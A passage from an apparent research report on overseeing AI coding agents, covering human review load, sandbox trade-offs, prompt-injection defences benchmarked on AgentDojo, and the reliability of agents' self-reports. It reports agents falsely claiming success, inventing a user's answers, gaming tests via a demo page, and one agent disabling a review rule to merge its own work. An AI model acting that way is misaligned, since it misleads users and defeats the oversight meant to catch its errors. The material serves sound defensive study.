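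An artefact is also useful when the harm comes from a combination of steps, as in the earlier example of an agent that publishes customer records in a test file. A reviewer would see the customers' names in the finished pull request. But the review has to happen before the push, because a public branch exposes the records whether or not anyone merges it.

These conditions are reasons to consider review, but they don't settle every case. A message confirming a meeting reaches another person and can't be unsent, yet the risk of a mistake in it would rarely justify an approval step. Review adds only delay when the agent is answering a question from files it can read, experimenting in a copy that the user will delete, or repeating a change that a person has already accepted on the same inputs. In an emergency, that delay may be harmful. If an access token has leaked, an agent that can cancel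 it should do so at once, because a replacement is easy to issue and waiting gives the thief more time to use the token.

### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This is the most direct evidence that people examine a complete proposal more critically than a single command.

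One of several other explanations for the gap is that a rejection means something different in each case. According to Anthropic's documentation, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell Claude what to change. A developer who likes the plan for the glob upgrade but also wants the changelog updated might choose this option. Many of the 39% may therefore be requests for a revision rather than refusals of something dangerous.

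A plan also contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes one of them may send the whole plan back. If users refused each prompt independently 3% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in a job with 16 prompts would be about 39%. Refusals aren't independent, and Anthropic doesn't publish the number of prompts per plan, but the calculation shows that people could be as critical of a whole job when they answer individual prompts as when they review a plan.

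The jobs probably differ as well. Users often choose plan mode for a particular job, presumably when it is large or they are unsure how to do it. Many permission prompts are for harmless commands that no careful reader would refuse.

Some of the gap could still come from closer attention. A plan appears once, in plain language, and approving it can switch the session to auto mode, so the user has a good reason to read it. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, not the finished work. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers put dangerous commands into permission prompts, not into plans or pull requests. A fair comparison would plant the same fault in all three and count how many people noticed it in each.

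### A company that doubled its pull requests

People can do only so many reviews, however good each one is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

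| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level, although in their main estimate the researchers attribute a smaller increase, to 1.46 times, to AI. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate drifted down six points, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat.

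The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% before the change to about 32% afterwards, which means their number grew about ninefold.

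The merge rate stayed steady, but it partly measures how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high because they have become more lenient. The steady revert rate is better evidence that the lost review made little difference, since careless review should let through more changes that someone later has to reverse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure covers outages, undetected defects or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

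Such averages are even less informative about rare, serious harm. If one pull request in 10,000 contained a leaked password, the whole dataset would contain about 20 such requests, too few to change the revert rate noticeably. Reverting them also wouldn't make the passwords secret again. To find out whether reviewers catch such problems, the company would need to plant some in proposed changes and record who noticed.

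The decline seems to reflect a shortage of reviewers more than special trust in AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get human review as the others, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. However, the labels weren't assigned at random, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried one, which left few unlabelled ones for comparison.

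This company also had unusually favourable conditions for using AI, with no limit on spending and many new repositories. Other companies may see smaller increases in output and less strain on their reviewers.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Most other studies use public repositories, where the results depend heavily on what counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. But in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review, compared with 65% of the human ones.

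Many of those reviews came from other AI systems. Among the reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones. Counting reviews by people and AI together as well, a person took part in about 30% of all pull requests in both groups. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human ones. Such a comment shows that a person was involved but doesn't show that they had judged the code.

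The person who reviews an agent's work is often the one who assigned it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The developer who invoked the agent knows what the job was for, but may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on how researchers classify this developer.

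People may develop approval fatigue when reviewing finished work, as well as when answering prompts. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical size of agents' pull requests didn't change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same dataset, found that the rise persisted after accounting for the date and size of each change.

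The agents may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit explains the pattern better because reviewers also commented less, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

Other studies, however, found signs of more review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the level for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones but merged faster. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Yu and colleagues, because a project can start reviewing more of its agents' work while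 each reviewer looks less closely.

Approval seems to hold agents back where merging really depends on it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests handled by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and nearly all approved work merged in both groups. Without such approval, 61% of the human pull requests still merged, mostly because their authors merged them, which an agent without merge access can't do. Among the agents' unapproved pull requests, 12% merged.

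### Using review time well

Confining agents less tightly, or interrupting them less, lets them produce more for people to review. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and that the robotics company Nuro runs agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning. Anthropic doesn't report how thoroughly anyone reads them.

Operators can reduce reviewers' load by capping the number of pull requests per run, and limiting their size may also help. Among pull requests meant to make software faster, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found a median of 130.5 changed lines in those by agents and 81 in those by humans. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the humans', though the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference. But splitting the glob upgrade into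 ten tiny pull requests wouldn't help much, because no reviewer could then judge whether the upgrade was complete.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to track which code people have stopped reading. At the company they studied, automated reviewers took over much of the work. These reviewers can check every line without getting tired, but using them means relying on a model's judgement, and the errors that action reviewers make are a reason for caution. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

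In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether people at AI laboratories understand the work they are responsible for. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human comments per line, and they argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible would explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could. Auditing a sample takes far less time than reviewing everything closely, and the prospect of an audit gives people a reason to read what they approve.

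### What the artefact leaves out

More careful reading would not solve every problem, because an artefact shows only the result of the work. If the agent sent a private key to a stranger along the way, the harm was done before a reviewer opened the pull request.

A disposable copy of the repository protects the original files, but not the credentials beside them or the services the agent can contact, so the agent also has to work in a sandbox. GitHub's design withholds credentials and filters network traffic for this reason. Letting an agent "work freely" therefore depends on much of the confinement that advocates of a tight sandbox recommend.

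The usual answer for actions the sandbox still permits is to attach the agent's self-report and the record of its actions to the artefact. GitHub's workflows already collect much of that record. The firewall logs the destinations the agent contacts, a proxy logs its exchanges with the model, and a gateway logs its tool calls. GitHub recommends that business customers use a session identifier to link an agent's commits and pull requests to the rest of its activity. It also recommends that they spot-check the full transcripts for high-risk repositories, which they have to do in GitHub's web interface because the transcripts can't be exported.

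A reviewer with 20 pull requests to read won't also read hundreds of commands for each. Software could extract a few facts from the record and place them beside the code: every outside address the agent contacted, any credential file it opened, and any test it disabled. The agent's report would add what the record can't show, such as an assumption the agent didn't check about how the new version of glob treats hidden files. The reviewer could then compare the report with the extracted facts, though that works only if the record is complete and someone investigates the differences.

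A confident report attached to the work may persuade a reviewer who reads it before the code. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier to avoid the same risk. Reviewers could guard against it by reading the changes and the extracted facts first, and the agent's report last.

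## How much usefulness a sandbox costs

The limits that an agent needs even in a disposable copy can also block legitimate work. In the glob upgrade, an agent cut off from the package registry couldn't do the job at all, while one cut off from the test database could finish it but would have to skip some tests. No single number captures both kinds of loss, so a fair account of the cost needs several:

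- the share of whole tasks that the agent completes correctly;
- the share of harmless actions that the barrier refuses, which may or may not cost the agent the task;
- the time people spend setting up the barrier, answering its requests and sorting out its mistakes;
- the time the job takes to finish, for which researchers often substitute the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

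These figures mean little without the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted. A barrier that blocked nothing would show no loss on any of the four measures. The attack success rate can also mislead, because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent had often put off financial tasks whose details were incomplete. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that they could measure the defence rather than the agent's reluctance.

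### A sandbox tested on 313 cases

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured attacks and refusals for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. The design follows the accounting rule that nobody should approve their own request. One component proposes an action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. Another component carries out what the gate allowed, and an auditor reviews the log. The operating system's sandbox adds another limit.

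The 313 cases include 54 ordinary actions, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 dangerous ones in disguise, such as a deletion that refers to a protected file by an unusual path. The rest test broken components and tampering with approvals. Jing's main attack figure covers the 117 disguised actions that could run.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks allowed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
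| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full design without the sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The full design with the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Adding the sandbox stopped 27 more attacks, but the sandbox also refused 6 of the 54 harmless actions. Jing traces the refusals to a mismatch between two lists of writable locations. The gate allowed writes to the workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working folder, so some actions passed the gate and then failed. An operator might avoid some of these refusals by making the lists match.

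The study tested only 54 harmless actions, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. It also has one author and used one machine, and the last row of the table comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing corrected that model's refusals from 11 to 6 after finding that it had treated some read-only actions as writes. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect (7.6%). These were not the attacks the model had predicted, so the close match with the model's 7.7% is partly luck. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran 88 attacks with and without it, and it stopped 45 that otherwise went through.

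A refusal rate for single actions can also understate how often whole jobs are affected. If a job needed ten actions and the sandbox refused each independently 11.1% of the time, only about 31% of jobs would run without a refusal. Real refusals cluster because they share a cause, so a job that needs the temporary area might have several actions refused, while one that stays inside the working folder might have none.

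Jing's figures leave out human time because they count a request for approval as permission. The effect is clearest in a separate test, where Jing gave three models no barrier except an instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. Claude Opus 5 held up only 1 of 30 harmless actions by this count, but let 53 of 59 disguised attacks through. Someone would also have had to answer its requests for confirmation, which it made in 28.0% of its decisions on harmless actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made them in 62.7%.

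### Defences tested on AgentDojo

Many studies of prompt injection use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. It checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's hidden instruction. The defences below confine an agent by limiting which tools it may call and with what inputs, but they are not operating-system sandboxes.

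*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compares its defence with earlier ones on several models, including Qwen3-max. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) does the same on 15 models with public weights, 13 of them small enough for an agent that runs locally.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-max (Li and colleagues)** | | | |
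| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | – |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 12.95 times the running time |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 1.63 times the running time |
| **Average of 15 models (Xu and colleagues)** | | | |
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 tokens per task |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 tokens per task |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 tokens per task |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 tokens per task |

Each team had an interest in its own defence doing well, and Li and colleagues measured running time on only some of their runs. The zeros also apply only to AgentDojo. On a benchmark whose attacks unfold over long tasks, attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 35.2% of the time with CaMeL in place and 29.4% with ToolFence.

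Attacks can again fail because the agent does little. Xu and colleagues found that with DRIFT, another defence, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack.

Testing a defence only on tasks without an attack can overstate how much it reduces an agent's usefulness, because attacks disrupt an undefended agent's legitimate work. Under attack, Qwen3-max completed 55.2% of its tasks with no defence, 62.1% with ToolFence and 45.2% with CaMeL.

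### Why CaMeL loses tasks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole job. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. To get information from an email or web page, the program passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks this against security rules before each call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result. An instruction hidden in the calendar could corrupt the text of that email, but it couldn't make the agent send a second one.

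The planning model fails some tasks because it has to write the program before it has seen any of the material. An ordinary agent can call a tool and look at what comes back, but CaMeL's program has to fit the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output, and presents this as a modest, one-time job. Many programs also contain errors. Xu and colleagues found that on 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of tasks ended without a program that could run, even after up to ten repair attempts. On Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%.

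Even with better programming, CaMeL would still fail at some tasks. Its programs can repeat steps and choose between them based on an email's contents, but only if the planning model foresaw those steps. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a colleague's emailed to-do list, the planning model can't know which tools the list will require. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works, found that most defences can't support tasks that depend on context the agent finds while working.

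### Permissions that change during the job

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for jobs like the to-do list. A model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for the colleague's email. Once the agent has read the list, the model might propose letting it read other recent messages and post a summary to Slack. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each proposal widens the agent's permissions. Proposals that widen them need approval, and the rest take effect automatically.

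With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that task completion held up. Only 6% of the changes to the rules widened permissions. The main test simulated a careless user by approving all of these automatically. When a person reviewed them instead, no attacks succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) later reran Progent with handwritten rules and also found no successful attacks.

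Progent did much worse in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where small models wrote the rules. The rules blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes agents attempted under attack, but let hundreds of attacks through. How much Progent reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model that writes its rules.

CapLite avoids this problem by having ordinary software derive the rules from the descriptions of the tools. It lets the agent send a message or payment only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. If the recipient's name appears only in an email, CapLite prompts the user for approval. The benchmark had no user to answer, so Xu and colleagues counted these approval requests as failures. They made up 8–12% of the tasks CapLite failed. Shi and colleagues had instead counted every approval request as granted. Neither approach measures how long a person would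 take to answer.

Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence one at a time to see how much each part reduced task completion. They used Llama 3.3 70B on a different benchmark and measured completion under attack. Without the check on details such as a payment's recipient, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while completion rose by only 0.7 percentage points, so the check had barely reduced completion. ToolFence also has a model that can grant a missing permission during the job. Removing it meant that all permissions were fixed at the start, and completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8% while attack success barely changed.

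Defences may add less security to newer models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A strict allowlist of payees reduced task completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The allowlist also stopped seven tool calls that attackers had induced, although no attack had succeeded without it. With only 20 trials per condition, the test could easily have missed a rare successful attack.

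### Choosing which ability to remove

An operator can also remove one ability and keep the others. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows them reads the private data and sends it out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack.

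Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes something or communicates externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent whose job requires all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

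An attack can still succeed against an agent with only two of the properties. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's announcement, labels any pair "Safe" in a diagram, but the accompanying text describes the rule only as a way to avoid the most serious consequences. An agent with no access to private data could still read a stranger's message and follow its instructions to email an employee asking for approval of a risky change.

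Meta's example is an assistant that reads messages from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar assistant and three things a user might ask of it: summarise the status of a project, tell regular collaborators about a vacation, and answer an email with information from other recent emails. Each choice of what to remove would affect these jobs differently:

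| Ability removed | What the assistant could still do | What it could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Draft messages from details the user types in | Summarise the project, identify the regular collaborators or look up what a sender wants to know |
| Untrusted content | Work from notes and calendar entries the user wrote | Read incoming mail, including the email it is supposed to answer |
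| Outside communication | Summarise the project and draft both messages | Send either message |

Removing outside communication reduces usefulness least here, since the user can read the drafts and send them. Under Meta's broader rule, the assistant also couldn't delete messages or move them between folders. The operator would have to block less obvious ways for data to leave as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an image in a chatbot's answer can leak data, because displaying it may send a request to an address the attacker chose.

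Even if an agent accepts mail only from colleagues, a colleague can forward a stranger's message. Having one session read outside mail and another send replies has a similar weakness, because any notes passed between them could carry the attacker's instructions.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer finer choices than removing an ability outright. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They propose six patterns, which would limit the email assistant in different ways:

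- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. The assistant could send a standard vacation notice but couldn't summarise a project.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of actions before reading anything. It could send today's schedule to the boss but couldn't add a step because of something in the calendar.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each message and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the message contains an invoice. The assistant could gather invoices but would struggle to combine several discussions into a summary.
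- In the dual LLM pattern, one model uses tools without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text without having tools. The assistant could prepare a reply, but the model that sends it couldn't check whether it made sense.
- Code-then-execute is CaMeL's approach. The assistant could message a varying number of collaborators, but it couldn't rewrite its program after an unexpected reply.
- In context minimisation, the system discards the user's original wording once the model has turned it into a request. This protects against some malicious prompts that users paste in, but the final answer may miss details that the request left out.

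Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that planning in advance would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because incoming messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. They did not measure this, and the emailed to-do list is a counterexample. Li and colleagues give another, in which a website emails a one-time code and tells the user to enter it on a confirmation page. How much the patterns reduce usefulness depends on how often people delegate such jobs. Even with a fixed plan, a hidden instruction could make the assistant include confidential information in a reply it was already going to send.

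### Do looser settings raise output?

Benchmarks don't show how much more work people get done when an agent interrupts them less. Anthropic reports a 25% rise in pull requests among business users of auto mode in ordinary use, but it doesn't describe the study design or say how many people the figure covers. The comparison could be with other users at the same companies or with the same people before they switched.

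Comparing people who chose a setting with people who didn't can't establish that the setting made the difference. Suppose heavy users of Claude Code ship 15 pull requests a month and light users ship 5, whatever mode they use. If 50% of auto mode users and 30% of other users are heavy users, the two groups average 10 and 8 pull requests. Auto mode users would then ship 25% more even though the mode had no effect.

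Comparing the same people before and after the switch would remove this difference, but other changes could still affect the comparison. A team might adopt auto mode when a better model comes out, or when it starts a project that suits agents. The number of pull requests can also rise because each one is smaller, and a rise may come with less review, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

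Anthropic could measure the effect by randomly assigning the default mode among users who had never chosen one, then comparing how much of their work was merged and how often someone later reversed it. A weaker test would use the existing rollout. Enterprise customers still had to opt in after auto mode became the default on some other plans, so Anthropic could compare how output changed in the two groups. This would avoid the problem of users choosing their own mode, but the plans have different kinds of customers.

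The 25% figure is also weak evidence of how much a sandbox reduces an agent's usefulness. Auto mode replaces a person's approval with a model's, so any gain would come from shorter waits and not from wider access. Auto mode also refuses some actions itself, and at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the percentage doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

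### How a sandbox can make an agent more useful

The studies above mostly compare a confined agent with an unconfined one that never has to wait for permission. Many operators wouldn't let an agent run unconfined and without approval on a machine that matters. If they would otherwise have to approve each command, a sandbox can make the agent more useful. Anthropic's report of 84% fewer permission prompts fits this argument, though it doesn't measure how much work the agent finished.

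In the glob upgrade, the agent may need several rounds of tests to find every line that uses the old function name. If each round needs approval and the developer leaves for an hour, the work stops at the first request. In a sandbox with access to the package registry, the agent could have the tests passing by the time the developer returns.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same advantage in an agent that answers questions from a company's databases. One way to protect it is to keep the query results away from the model, but then the agent can't tell whether the data answer the question, so it can't refine its queries. Another is to run its analysis code in a sandbox. They judge that this doesn't reduce the agent's usefulness at all. But the sandbox doesn't stop the agent from revealing confidential data in its answers, so an operator might still need other limits.

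Well-chosen restrictions may also keep an agent from wasting effort. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, though it completed far fewer tasks. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, report a better result for SEAgent, their system for controlling which tools and agents can pass information to each other. In tests with several cooperating agents, it raised the goal completion rate by up to 10.7% and cut token use by more than 38%. In other tests, it matched the unprotected agent's completion rate. An earlier design called IsolateGPT, which keeps each tool in its own compartment, reduced task success by up to 34%. These are again the developers' own comparisons.

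Whether a sandbox saves time depends on how long its refusals take to sort out. If a developer would otherwise have to approve all 54 of Jing's harmless actions, at 20 seconds each, that would take 18 minutes. With the sandbox, 48 of the actions run without any attention and 6 fail. The sandbox therefore saves time if the failures take less than three minutes each to sort out on average, not counting the initial set-up. A missing folder might take one minute to add, but a database driver that ignores the proxy could take an afternoon to fix. A developer who has already switched off the approval prompts has no approval time to save, so the sandbox is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage to justify the time spent on it.

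## Whether an agent's report can be believed

A developer who gives an agent a loose sandbox, or none, depends more on the agent's account of what it did. Most of the experiments on self-reports described earlier put agents in situations designed to bring out misbehaviour. They show that agents can report falsely, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Misreporting in ordinary use

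Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions that developers had published or agreed to share. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. In 22.58% of those, the agent had misreported the state of its work. Typically, it said that a feature, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

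The 22.58% is therefore a share of developers' complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained a misreport that the method found. The categories also overlap. In 27.56% of the misreports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by failing to meet a requirement and then reporting that it had met it.

The method relies on developers' objections in the log, so it misses cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the code without comment. The episodes it did find seem mostly valid. Two experts confirmed 93% of a sample of 200, and the model's labels for the kind of failure matched the experts' in 84% of a sample of 100.

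Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less frequent per user message, but misreports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than honest reporting, because correct code is easier to measure. However, the growth in this share was not statistically significant when they analysed command-line and code-editor sessions separately. Part of the rise could be explained by command-line sessions becoming more common later in the period, since misreports made up more of the complaints in those sessions (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors).

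In 2026, other researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling" instead of relying on complaints. They defined overselling as communication that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was materially better, more complete or better verified than the session's evidence supported. An agent could oversell by sounding certain about something it hadn't checked, leaving out an error it had seen, or claiming work it hadn't done. It didn't have to intend to mislead, and a later correction didn't cancel the false claim.

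They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that supplied part of their data. They counted an instance as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unverified code going live. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

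The rate of severe evasion of monitoring was 1.9%. In one case, an agent removed the rule that required a review before a merge, merged its own work, and then restored the rule. Nearly half of the cases came from a single developer, whose instructions contained unusually explicit review rules, so the rate depends heavily on whose sessions are in the sample.

The researchers revised the judge's instructions after checking its decisions on 100 random sessions and comparing them with a small set they had labelled by hand, but they give no error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe finding and could overturn it. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases that Opus 5 missed. Misleading omissions were especially hard to find, because the judge had to search the whole session for something that never happened. The true rate of severe overselling may therefore be higher than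 1.8%. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat, according to Tang and colleagues, so Opus 5 was mostly judging other Claude models.

The 1.8% and 22.58% figures don't conflict, since the first is a share of sessions and counts only severe cases, while the second is a share of complaints and counts misreports of any severity. But they aren't independent evidence, because both groups used SWE-chat.

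Reports can be far less reliable than either figure suggests. One developer ran a browser agent 160 times on four tasks, using two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. After each run, separate software checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent. Both models completed a login task every time. On the other three tasks, 91 of 120 runs failed while the agent reported success. Another five hit the step limit without reaching a conclusion, and the agent never reported failure.

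The developer cautions that this applies only to these tasks and conditions. In a separate test that cut off the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the failure honestly in 18 of 20 runs. The agents seemed to detect an obvious interruption but not a subtle mistake. One person designed, ran and wrote up the tests, and nobody else has repeated them. Both models are also much weaker than the leading models.

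### Why reports are false

An agent might wrongly report that all tests pass because training has rewarded it for appearing successful, because it misread the results, or because the failure is missing from the condensed history it works from. The conversation often doesn't show which of these happened. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the misreports they found.

An agent that training has rewarded for appearing successful may try to pass the check rather than do the job. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes behaviour that fits this explanation. The three Microsoft researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a table for web pages as a reusable library in a different programming framework. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could use 222 tests of the table's behaviour and see each test's name and result,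 but not its code. The tests needed a working page, so they ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

Agents used the tests in 11 of those 12 runs and passed 221 or 222 of them each time. But in seven runs, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration page, while the library's own version was unused or missing. One agent reported that it had implemented the table's building blocks, along with sorting, selection and resizing, but had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents all built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests when the researchers ran the tests afterwards.

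Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents passed them. They also leave open whether training is responsible, and they studied only one task. Still, the final reports were false, and a developer could easily miss this because the impressive test results made the claim about the library look well supported.

Agents also make honest mistakes. In earlier runs of the browser test, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B logged in to a website and correctly reasoned that the "Logout" link showed it had succeeded. It then clicked the link, which logged it out. In its final report, it cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as proof that it had logged in. This happened in 34 of 89 runs. The agent described the page accurately but drew the wrong conclusion, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything.

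Lost context can make even a careful agent repeat something false. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code, which condenses long sessions into summaries for later use. A script was supposed to send a series of queries to an online service and save the results in a file. Two results appeared on the screen, but a time limit ended the script before it saved them. The summary recorded both queries as completed and included their results. A new session, running on a different Claude model, treated them as confirmed, and so did a separate Claude chat when the user mentioned them. When somebody later opened the file, it contained no successful results.

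The summary had left out the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, which in this case showed that something had ended the program early. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends keeping exit codes with their output and marking a result as unconfirmed if its command ended abnormally. The paper documents one case in detail and three similar ones from the same user's work within 48 hours, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of the episodes they classified to lost context, although it may also explain some of the misreports whose cause they couldn't determine.

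These errors have different remedies. Checking the page again could correct a misreading, and better summaries could prevent the error about the script, but an agent's learned tendency to overstate should be addressed in training.

### What a report of "no problems" means

Recall and precision measure how well an agent's reports reveal problems. Recall is the share of tasks with a real problem in which the agent reports it, so faults stay hidden when recall is low. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. If it is low, reviewers waste time on false alarms and may start ignoring the reports.

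As an illustration, suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 100 of which have a problem, and that its reports have a recall of 60% and a precision of 80%:

| | Agent reports a problem | Agent reports no problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task has a problem | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Task is sound | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of the 925 tasks with a clean report, 40 have a problem. A clean report therefore lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of a problem from 10% to 4.3%, but a developer who accepted all 925 tasks without checking the work would still accept the 40 faulty ones.

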